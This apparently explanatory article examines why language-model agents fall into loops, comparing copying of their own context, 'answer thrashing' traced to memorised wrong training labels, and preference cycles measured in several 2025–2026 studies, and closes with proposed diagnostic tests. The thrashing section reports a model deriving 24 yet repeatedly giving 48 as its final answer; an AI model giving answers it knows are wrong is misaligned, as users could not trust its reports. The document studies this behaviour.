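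Some large models loop when they operate a phone or a computer by looking at the screen. Qwen3-VL, a 235-billion-parameter model that can read images, spent 32.6% of its actions on loops in a set of Android tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, the share was 1.4% in one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% in another. *TIDE* breaks down some agents' loops by type of action, and for most of those agents about half of the looping actions were clicks. An agent that misjudges the position of a button clicks beside it, sees an unchanged screen, and clicks in the same place again. Its plan is reasonable but it is wrong about where the button is, so the repetition is closer to a mistaken choice than to copying.

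### A loop that false reports can break

Some agents repeat a whole series of actions, which looks more like the cycle of hotels described at the beginning. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, observed this with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. It has four movable parts, each with two positions, and some parts block others in ways the agent has to discover. The aim is to move one particular part within 20 steps. The agents often moved part A, then B, then C, and later repeated the same series.

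In a simulation of the puzzle, Zenkri and Brock randomly gave OpenAI's GPT-4o false reports that a part had moved when it had not, or the reverse, without changing the puzzle itself. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of the reports were false, then declined as the reports became less reliable. Repeated series of actions followed the opposite pattern, occurring in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and about a quarter less often at the 40% level.

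Zenkri and Brock suggest that the bad information disrupted the loops rather than improving the model's reasoning. When a part is blocked, an accurate report shows the same state as before, and nothing in it prompts a different action. A false report changes the state the agent sees, so it may try something else. This resembles the deletion test with the office agent, which repeated its action when its context stayed the same.

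Copying alone does not predict this result very well, because the false reports left the agent's past actions in place for it to copy. The result does not point to a preference cycle either, because the agent had the same goal throughout and the false reports changed only its information about the puzzle. However, there were only 30 trials at each level of noise, and Zenkri and Brock present the reduction in loops as a possible mechanism, not a proven one. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

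### Loops without writing

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with a kind of model that comes closer to choosing in the everyday sense. A decision model such as Jev reads the goal, the current situation and the history, then scores each permitted action instead of writing out an action token by token. The software carries out the highest-scoring action.

These models loop too. In one household game, the task was to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev put in a tomato that it had not cooled, then repeatedly examined, opened and closed the microwave until it ran out of steps. Each time, the software picked the action that the model scored highest.

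Yu and colleagues wrote a rule to stop this. If Jev had already taken an action twice in the same situation and proposed it again, the software took the best-scoring action that had not reached this limit. Jev's completion rate rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on household tasks and from 39% to 62% in a navigation game. A lower-scored action was thus often more useful, which suggests that the repeated action scored highest for some reason other than being the best way to reach the goal. The scores could still reflect a form of copying, since Jev's input includes its past actions, and these may raise the scores of the same actions later. But such a loop can't build up the way a repeated sentence does, where each copied token makes the next one more likely.

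Blocking repeats raised success here but not in Gumaan's office. The difference may come from what the agent can do next. Jev always has a list of valid actions to choose from, while the office agent had to write a correct call itself and often could not.

### How much of the looping is copying?

Gumaan's free runs offer the nearest thing to an estimate of how many repeats are copied. When the harness replaced the failed call with a description, exact repeats fell from 31% of failed calls to 16%. Taken at face value, about half of the repeats depended on having the call in the context, and the agent produced the other half without it. The estimate is very uncertain. It comes from 24 tasks and one model with half a billion parameters, and the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to the removal of nearly all repeats. The copied share could well be higher in the SmolLM2 models,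 which copied failed calls much more readily in the controlled test.

Copying seems to explain at most a small part of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls, since a verbatim record makes repeats less likely. But Chen and colleagues studied calls that had returned a result. No comparable test exists for failed calls, in this model or any larger one.

Even less is known about the most capable models. With its full history available, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a call and got the same result in 21.3% of the CodeGym tasks that Chen and colleagues gave it, but they did not test whether it was copying. In the three text games that Yu and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every task when it was in control throughout, so any loops it fell into did not stop it from finishing. Gumaan's measurement needs only a few hundred runs of a model per test, so it is practical to repeat on large open models. But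 it also needs the model's probability for a string that the experimenter supplies, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide to outsiders.

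## What is happening when a model swings between two answers?

In some loops, the model gives one answer, takes it back, gives another, then returns to the first. This looks like an agent whose preferences keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes a case with unusually good evidence about the cause.

### Twenty-four or forty-eight

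The problem was to find the area of a triangle. The model reduced it to $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, and multiplying both sides by −2 gives $S = 24$. The model first wrote 48, then did the multiplication, got 24, confirmed it, and gave 48 as its final answer. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote. It corrected itself several more times but ended with 48 each time, and eventually wrote that it would answer 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its response to the problem derives 24 in one sentence and gives the area as 48 in the next.

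Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and found a number of cases during training. The training software rewards a model when its answer matches a stored answer, called the label, and in many of these cases the label was wrong. In the triangle problem the label was 48, so training had rewarded the model for a wrong answer.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. The first, an attribution graph, traces an output back through the internal features that contributed to it. The graph for the answer "48" led back to a feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Applied to a token of the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

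### A copied passage can look like indecision

A repetition loop can produce a very similar record. Suppose a model has written "The answer is 48. No, the answer is 24" a few times and has begun to copy it. The two numbers now alternate only because both are in the copied passage, though the model looks undecided to a reader. The sentence about the lunar crater contains "southern" and then "northern", so the looping model alternated between those two words for as long as it ran, but nobody would take that as indecision between south and north.

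A model that is evenly divided between two numbers gives each a probability of about one half when it has to write one, while a model deep in a copied passage gives nearly all the probability to whichever number comes next in the pattern. These probabilities are better evidence of which is happening than expressions of doubt, because a model can copy "wait, no" as easily as anything else.

However, copying is a poor explanation of the triangle case. The wording changed from round to round, and the model left the loop and wrote an orderly response. The changing wording is weak evidence by itself, because reasoning models often repeat ideas in new words before they start to repeat sentences. The internal evidence is stronger, because the feature for "48" was active before the model had written anything, so the first 48 can't have been copied from its earlier output. Copying would have been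 the better explanation if the attribution graph had led back mainly to earlier 48s in the model's own reasoning and the rounds had become identical.

Even if the problem statement contributed, repetition may also have played a supporting part. By the end of the transcript the model had written 48 many times, often just after "the answer is", and the self-reinforcement effect would make another 48 more likely there.

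### Why two options don't make a cycle

Another reading is that the model's preference kept reversing, so that it favoured 24 at one moment and 48 at the next. This wouldn't be a preference cycle in the usual sense, which needs at least three options. In a three-option cycle, each pair has a clear winner, but the three options can't be ranked in a way that fits every pair. With only two options, a cycle would require the agent to strictly prefer A to B and also B to A, which is a contradiction because strict preference runs one way by definition.

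The alternative is a preference that depends on what the agent has just chosen. Write $X \succ_Y Y$ for "having just chosen $Y$, the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$". An agent can then alternate forever if

$$B \succ_A A \quad \text{and} \quad A \succ_B B$$

Many people want salad if they had soup yesterday, and soup if they had salad. These preferences don't contradict each other, because they apply in different circumstances. Once the options are described more fully, such a person has a consistent ranking, with "a change from yesterday" above "the same again". They might pay a little for each change and get the variety they paid for. An agent that didn't care about variety but always preferred whichever option it lacked would be worse off, because a trader could charge it for every swap and return it to where it started, as with a three-option cycle.

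An agent can alternate between A and B without strictly preferring either. If it is indifferent, it may pick either one each time, though it would have no reason to pay for the swap. An agent may also switch because it has learned something new. A record of A, B, A, B is therefore even weaker evidence of incoherent preferences than a record of A, B, C, A, B, C.

The triangle transcript doesn't fit a preference that flips after each choice. With such a preference, each answer would look wrong once the model had given it. But in the published excerpts, the model repeatedly calls 48 a mistake and never says this of 24. It also sometimes writes 48 twice in a row, where a flipping preference would have led to 24. Anthropic reports that a feature related to admitting slips of the tongue or typing errors was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. This is also consistent with 48 being a slip,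 although the feature may simply have been responding to the words "by accident".

A stable preference for 48 wouldn't explain why the model repeatedly tried to write 24. Training had rewarded 48, so the model may have come to favour that answer for the sake of the reward, but we would then expect it to write 48 and stop. The excerpts also contain no reasoning about rewards or grading. The case for a real reversal of preference would be stronger if the model had given a new reason each time it switched, and had stood by 48 while giving that answer.

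### A memorized answer and a calculated one

Anthropic concludes that the model had memorized a wrong answer, which conflicted with its correct reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Because this problem was mislabelled with the answer 48, any attempt that ended in 48 earned the reward, however bad the reasoning. The model could learn to recognize the problem and produce 48. Over the same period, it earned rewards for doing arithmetic properly on thousands of correctly labelled problems.

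A simple calculation shows how a fixed conflict of this kind can produce swings. Suppose that only 24 and 48 are in play, and that the score of 48 exceeds that of 24 by $d$. At temperature 1, the probability of writing 48 is

$$p(48) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Memory raises $d$ and calculation lowers it, by amounts that depend on the text just before the number. Immediately after "(−12)(−2) =", calculation should have the stronger effect. If $d$ is −3 there, the model writes 48 5% of the time. After "The answer is", memory should be stronger, because that is where training rewarded the number. If $d$ is 2 there, the model writes 48 about 88% of the time. These values are invented, but they show that the answer can swing because the text moves back and forth between calculating and answering, without the model reconsidering anything.

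The transcript roughly follows this pattern. The multiplication gives 24, and statements of the final answer mostly give 48. There are exceptions. The first 48 came directly after the equation, and the model wrote "THE ANSWER IS 24" just after pointing out its own error, when the preceding text was all about 48 being wrong.

The wrong label, the attribution graph and the activation oracle all suggest that the model's 48 came from memory, and most loops lack such consistent evidence. But this evidence comes from a single transcript, and the graph and the oracle only approximate what happens inside a model. A more direct test would have been to switch off the feature for "48" and see whether the model then answered 24, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this. Another test would be to change the numbers in the problem so that the correct answer is 30. If the model still kept writing 48, that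 would be strong evidence for memory.

Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use. The memory explanation predicts this, because users seldom ask the exact questions a model was trained on. But the behaviour is so rare that a pilot could easily have missed it.

### Slips without a wrong label

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported more cases and revised the explanation. A wrong label is not always the cause, because the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code. This suggests that any memorized sequence can intrude, whether or not it is an answer. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of these findings, describes two of the published examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" instead of the intended 405 or 810. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault"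 instead of the intended name, "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

In a repetition loop, the model copies text from its context, so removing that text should weaken the loop. A memorized sequence, such as the wrong variable name, is stored in the model's weights and will come back even in a fresh context. The two can combine, because each failed attempt to write the right name leaves another copy of the wrong one in the context.

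Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the response it had been trying to give. Occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. This outcome, too, is hard to reconcile with a preference for the intruding answer, since the model could simply have given that answer.

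Anthropic also averaged the model's internal activity over 40 cases. Representations of negative emotions, such as outrage and stubbornness, rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and fell back when it recovered. Whatever this means for the model's welfare, it suggests that the model registered the wrong answer as a problem from the start, before a loop could have caused frustration.

### When the model really is undecided

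Other swings look more like ordinary indecision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It switched between them 30 times before settling on one, without calling either a slip. Unlike Opus 4.6, it gave arguments for both. It noted that 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while choosing 1/3 meant treating the problem as better posed. At one point it put the odds at 50-50.

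As far as the excerpt shows, the model was trying to find the correct answer throughout and changed only its estimate of which answer that was, so this still isn't a reversal of preference. When the evidence is so evenly balanced, small differences in how the model words an argument, or in which token the software samples, can change that estimate. If every reconsideration were a fair coin toss, about half would change the answer, so 30 changes would take about 60 reconsiderations.

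Copying may have contributed in a less obvious way. After a dozen reversals, the context is full of announced final answers followed by second thoughts, which could make another reversal more likely even if it didn't favour either answer. Indecision would then explain why the model began to swing, and self-reinforcement would help explain why it went on for so long. Nobody seems to have tested this.

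A coding example comes closer to a matter of preference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a transcript in which the model had to decide which network names a program should treat as referring to the user's own computer. It chose `localhost` and names ending in `.localhost`, and called this final. Then it added `.local`, called that final, and went back and forth with growing irritation. The excerpt ends with its first choice. A design decision like this needn't have one correct answer, so the model could in principle have preferred each version in turn. But the reasons it mentioned were factual, such as what Firefox does and whether a changelog line affects the tests. A model that is unsure which of these facts matters will waver even if its goal stays the same.

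If a log recorded only the answers, each of these two transcripts would look much like the triangle transcript. The model's reasoning distinguishes them, but it isn't a perfect guide, since a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

### What later measurements can show

From Opus 4.8 on, the training sections of the system cards report on a broader behaviour, sustained uncertainty. Anthropic counts an episode if the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. The share of such episodes rose above 10% early in the later stages of Opus 4.8's training but had fallen by the end. Anthropic believes the drop was real, because nothing in the training penalized the model for expressing doubt. For Opus 5, the share never went above 4%.

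These rates are hundreds of times higher than the estimates for thrashing, so most of the episodes are probably not thrashing. The count also doesn't separate episodes by cause. It might well include a model that wrote 48 and corrected itself ten times, one that was weighing two good answers, or one that was copying a passage with both answers in it. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that conflicts with memory have become rarer.

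The system cards contain little about causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, distinguishes sustained uncertainty from bursts of frustration. Opus 4.8 was more prone to sustained uncertainty and Mythos 5 to bursts of frustration, and Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause of either. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of sustained uncertainty of the models compared, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes only about 1% of expressed distress to broken or impossible tasks. The rest arose on tasks that were difficult or hard to check. If a wrong label counts as a broken task, as it presumably should, cases like the triangle problem made up very little of the distress by September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the welfare assessment of the next model, released in November, contained few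 surprises. That remark isn't specifically about thrashing, but it makes a dramatic return of the behaviour unlikely.

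## What is a cycle of preferences, and do language models have them?

A preference cycle needs at least three options, unlike a swing between two answers. An agent that acts on such a cycle loses money or other resources.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It starts with A and 100 coins, and would pay the trader one coin for each swap. After one round of three swaps, it has A again but only 97 coins. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the offers. After 33 rounds, the agent has one coin left and the trader has gained 99.

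Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a version of this argument in 1955. It assumes that the agent also cares about coins. The agent would rather have A and 100 coins than A and 97, so it ends up worse off by its own standards. An agent that foresaw the whole series of offers might refuse the first one, which is one point of dispute about coherence arguments.

### Losing resources without a trader

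If an agent with cyclic preferences can move between the options by itself, and each move uses some of its resources, it will drain them without anyone exploiting it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who spends a lot of money on taxi rides because their preferences among cities run in a circle. The drivers charge an ordinary fare and needn't know the passenger's preferences.

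In another version, from an online discussion, a robot in a room would rather be near the bananas than the apples, the carrots than the bananas, and the apples than the carrots. If it starts beside the apples with 100 units of charge and each trip uses two, it makes 50 trips and stops beside the carrots with an empty battery.

This version is closer to how most software agents work, since they can change files, bookings or settings without anyone offering them a trade. It also shows that whether circular preferences produce a loop depends on the surroundings. If something blocked the way from the carrots back to the apples, the robot would make two trips and stay at the carrots. Its preferences would still be circular, but its log would look like that of a robot that likes carrots best.

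For an action loop to come from a preference cycle, five things have to be true:

1. The options stay the same under rewording. The travel agent prefers hotel B to hotel A whatever labels they carry and whichever comes first in the list.
2. The agent makes each move because of what the next option offers. If it chose hotel B for being close to the station, it would stay at A if B were far away.
3. Its strict preferences form a circle. Picking at random among options it likes equally doesn't count.
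4. It would pay for each step, in money, time or something else it values.
5. Its surroundings allow every step, including the one back to the start.

A repetition loop fails the rewording requirement, because the copies in the context make the model more likely to produce a particular string of tokens than other wordings of the same thing. Research on language models has mostly examined whether their preferences survive rewording and whether they form a cycle. In these studies, a model chooses between two options at a time, and the researchers check whether all its choices fit one ranking.

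### Why a count of cycles can mislead

A model with no preferences would often appear to have a cycle in the obvious test, which offers it every pair from a set of three options and checks whether its choices form a cycle. Suppose it picks either option in each pair with equal probability. The three choices then have eight equally likely outcomes. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse of all three), so the model produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

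A model with a perfectly consistent ranking will also produce cycles if it sometimes slips. If it follows its ranking with probability $p$ on every pair, the probability of a cycle is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

If its preferences really do run in a circle, and it follows each of them with probability $p$, the probability of a cycle is

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

| How often the model follows its preference | Cycles if it has a ranking | Cycles if its preferences are circular |
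|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 28% |
| 80% | 16% | 52% |
| 90% | 9% | 73% |
| 99% | 1% | 97% |

The two cases are easy to tell apart when the model is decisive, but almost impossible when it is close to guessing.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o broke transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The count apparently leaves out cases where the first two choices already rule out a cycle. If so, a judge that chose at random would break transitivity 50% of the time, and a judge with a consistent ranking would do so about 15% of the time if it made mistakes in only 6% of its choices. The rates alone therefore aren't evidence that any of these models has circular preferences.

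A fixed habit can produce a cycle too. Suppose a model always picks the first option it sees. If the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Swapping the order within each question would reverse every choice.

### One ranking with noise

To allow for slips, researchers use random utility models as the null hypothesis, the explanation they keep unless the data contradict it. Each option $i$ has a fixed score $\theta_i$. For every choice, the chooser adds a fresh random amount $\varepsilon$ to each score and takes the option with the higher total. It picks $i$ over $j$ if

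$$\theta_i + \varepsilon_i > \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the usual way of sampling a token is a model of this kind. The token scores are the fixed part, and temperature sets the size of the random part. In any one context, each token has a single score, so preferences among tokens can't form a cycle. A cycle can appear only across contexts, when the scores change from one question to the next.

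The proof applies to every token a model writes, including the word "northern" in the loop about the lunar crater. Being able to assign utilities to a model's tokens doesn't show that the model has preferences. To show that, the utilities would have to stay with the same options when the wording or order changes.

If the noise is of the same kind and size for every option, the probabilities must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability of choosing A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

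$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this rule on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair in four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. They measured how far the choices fell short of the rule and compared the result with that for 1,000 sets of choices simulated from a single noisy ranking.

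In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule more than noise could explain. This was still true when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. Some violations were full cycles. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

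However, some of the effects were tiny. With the prompt and order fixed, the average shortfall beyond what noise would produce was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Preferences can also break the rule without forming a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model is much less certain about A than about the others. If the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.2 for B and C, then A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 96% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. The rule requires the last figure to be at least 96%, yet all three majorities fit the ranking A, B, C. Chawla and colleagues' test assumes equal noise for all options, so it can't exclude a single ranking with unequal noise. Only full cycles, like the one about the athlete, can exclude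 such a ranking.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones for different answers. The idea comes from voting theory. As Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century, a majority of voters can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C even though every voter has a consistent ranking. The same could happen within a model that uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

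| Ranking, best first | B over A | C over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | yes | yes | no |
| B, A, C | yes | no | yes |
| A, C, B | no | yes | yes |

The model chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, each two-thirds of the time, even though none of the rankings it uses is circular.

How much a trader can exploit this depends on how often the model changes its ranking. If it draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts each swap two-thirds of the time, and the trader needs 4.5 offers on average to take three coins. If it keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation, it pays for at most two swaps and then refuses. Chawla and colleagues put each comparison to the models separately, so we can't tell from their data which of these would happen.

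They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings to the choices, and in most cases it predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human respondents. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, they found only one ranking, even though their test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise. Several rankings can't explain those rejections, but unequal noise might.

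The results on factual questions are a reason to be careful with the word "preference". In two of the rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities, and in the most heavily weighted ranking it was 41st. About 14% of the triples that included Denver broke the rule, compared with an average of under 6%. The cause was presumably confusion about Denver's size. Similar confusion might also explain some of the inconsistency in the moral dilemmas, where there is no correct answer to check against.

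There is a limit to how strong a cycle several rankings can produce. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps around a circle. For any mixture of such rankings, therefore,

$$p_{BA} + p_{CB} + p_{AC} \le 2$$

The mixture in the table is exactly at this limit. An agent that followed truly circular preferences 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings can reach.

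### Ranking moral values

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for both a single ranking and a mixture in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. Each scene showed a violation of one of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. In another, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. Each set covered all 21 pairs of values.

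The researchers took the probability of each choice directly from the first token of the answer, so their results contain no sampling noise.

| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ranking | 36 |
| Every choice follows one ranking with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| The choices fit some mixture of consistent rankings | 13 |

The majority choices in each of the other 24 sets contained at least one cycle. Seven values form 35 triples, and a single cycle among them is enough for the whole set to fail, so a 40% failure rate doesn't mean that 40% of the models' preferences were circular. Of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice over seven options, only 5,040 (0.24%) fit a ranking, so the models were consistent far more often than random choices would be. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

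The models did much worse when the researchers reversed the order of the two scenes, which changed the ranking or the location of the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation before the reversal and second from last after it. A choice that depends on which scene comes first isn't a stable preference between the scenes, whether or not it forms part of a cycle.

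Averaging can hide this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. But the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' rankings in individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

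The low count for mixtures is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures usually predicted choices well, because Wasson and colleagues applied a stricter test. A language model that always chose A over B and B over C would fail it by choosing A over C only 95% of the time. Chawla and colleagues allowed for random guesses and asked only which statistical model predicted better. They also pooled choices over four prompts and both orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit. Some of their rankings may therefore reflect the wording or order of the question instead of competing values. But wording and order can't explain everything, since a single ranking with equal noise also failed when both were fixed.

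### Few cycles, but strong effects of position

Buchanan and Foster found far fewer cycles in a study of investment choices. They asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Each pair appeared twice with the positions swapped, and they averaged the results to remove any bias towards one position. For triples in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, they checked whether the model also chose A over C.

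The rate was 100% for four of the models and at least 95.7% for the rest, except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%.

The simplicity of the options probably helped the models choose consistently. A formula that subtracts a multiple of the risk from the return described most models' choices well, and any fixed formula of this kind produces a ranking. All the models also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Jokes and moral conflicts aren't described by two numbers like these, so consistency about portfolios may not carry over to them.

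Before the correction for position, GPT-4o gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average when both options were the same portfolio. Even the most balanced model, Llama 3.1 8B, split about 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This shouldn't affect the choice between those two, but it changed the odds in every model. The score for Gemma 4 31B corresponds to roughly a 15-fold change.

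Buchanan and Foster point out that it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. But an option's position in a list could matter a great deal to an agent. Suppose a booking site always moves the current hotel to the bottom of its list, and the travel agent tends to pick the top one. The agent might keep switching among the same three hotels indefinitely, paying a fee each time. It would lose as much money as an agent with circular preferences, but the loop would stop if the site listed the current hotel first.

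### Do cycles disappear in more capable models?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' preferences form cycles. They used 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and pooled the answers from both orders of the two outcomes. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest models.

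The larger models were also more decisive. Greater decisiveness should make cycles caused by noise rarer and cycles caused by circular preferences more common, so the fall in cycles suggests that most of those in smaller models were noise. It doesn't rule out circular preferences in the largest models. A single cycle is enough for a money pump, and 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would still leave about 207,000 cycles.

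Chawla and colleagues present their findings as evidence against the kind of statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. However, that model lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so it can fit many of the violations, but not full cycles in the underlying probabilities, like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

Choices can also be free of cycles without reflecting coherent values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models on series that vary the intensity of some of the same outcomes step by step, such as from receiving $10 to receiving $500,000. If a model likes money, it should choose receiving the money over 30 other outcomes more often with each step. Across 100 such series, models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to affect its coherence more than its size did.

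Another weakness of the original study is that stating a preference for a kayak has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. In another, they picked which of two professional tasks to start on, from fields such as real estate or health care.

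More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Excluding six models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60 and a second, rank-based measure to −0.43, which was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 models without a strong bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Stronger models may therefore appear more coherent partly because the order of the options affects them less.

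The distinction between circular preferences and position bias matters for predicting what a model will do next. If the order of the options changes, a model with circular preferences will keep choosing in the same cycle, while one with a position bias won't. Wang and colleagues think the distinction shouldn't matter, since a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the only concern is whether someone could exploit the model, because a trader who knows that a model always takes the first option can exploit it too.

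Most of these results are compatible. Larger models seem to have few cycles among options they can clearly distinguish, and GPT-5.2's lead on the moral scenes fits this pattern. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also supports it. For seven recent models choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies, a single ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. Position, wording and particular items that confuse a model account for much of the remaining inconsistency. It is still unclear whether the full cycles that remain after controlling for position and wording come from several competing rankings or from something closer to circular preferences.

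### From choices to actions

None of these studies reports a preference cycle driving an agent's actions. The researchers collected separate choices and assembled them into cycles afterwards. Even in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the trial ended after the model chose a task and worked on it. No model had to pay to swap A for B and then decide whether to pay again to swap B for C. The studies therefore don't show whether a model would pay for every step, or whether it would continue after returning to the option it started with.

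It is also uncertain how much the preferences in these studies influence behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models' preferences could be used to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. If preferences hardly affect what a model does, a cycle among them is unlikely to keep an agent in a loop.

A cycle that appears in separate questions might not persist in a real series of swaps either. After the first swap, the agent's context would contain a record of what it had given up and what it had paid. An irrelevant third portfolio is enough to change a model's odds, so this record could well change its next choice. It might lead the agent to stop before buying back what it had just sold. Or the agent might copy the earlier swaps, in which case a loop that began with circular preferences could continue as a repetition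 loop.

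## How can one tell which kind of loop a record shows?

A log is rarely enough to tell what caused a loop. To find out, someone has to change one thing about the agent's situation and see whether its next move changes too. Researchers have run several tests of this kind on language models, and a few others are easy to propose.

### Three libraries

Suppose a software agent maintains a program that draws charts using a library, a package of ready-made code. The agent replaces library X with Y, then Y with Z, then Z with X. Before each change, it writes a short explanation: Y is faster than X, Z is easier to maintain than Y, and X takes up less space than Z. The program works after every change. The agent completes this cycle five times before anyone looks at the log.

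The explanations suggest a preference cycle, but the agent may be copying them along with the commands. The table gives invented results for a clear repetition loop and a clear preference cycle. Except where noted, each figure is the probability that the agent switches to Y when the program is back on X after five rounds.

| What the tester does | Copying | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 97% | 90% |
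| Starts with X and no earlier rounds | 30% | 90% |
| Describes the earlier changes instead of quoting them | 35% | 88% |
| Gives the libraries new names | 33% | 87% |
| Asks in a fresh context for Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z | 55%, 48%, 40% | 91%, 88%, 90% |
| Charges 10 credits per switch | 96% | 14% |
| Measures the entropy of the explanation in rounds 1 and 5 | 1.1 and 0.02 nats per token | 1.1 and 0.9 nats per token |

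Real results will seldom be this clean, and every one of these tests can mislead.

### Adding earlier copies

The most direct test for copying is to write histories with zero, one, two and five rounds and compare the probability of the same next command. In the copying case, that probability might rise from 30% to 50%, 75% and 97%, while in the preference case it might stay near 90%. Every change in the history should get the same neutral reply, such as "change saved", because a report that the program now runs faster would give the agent a reason to make the change again.

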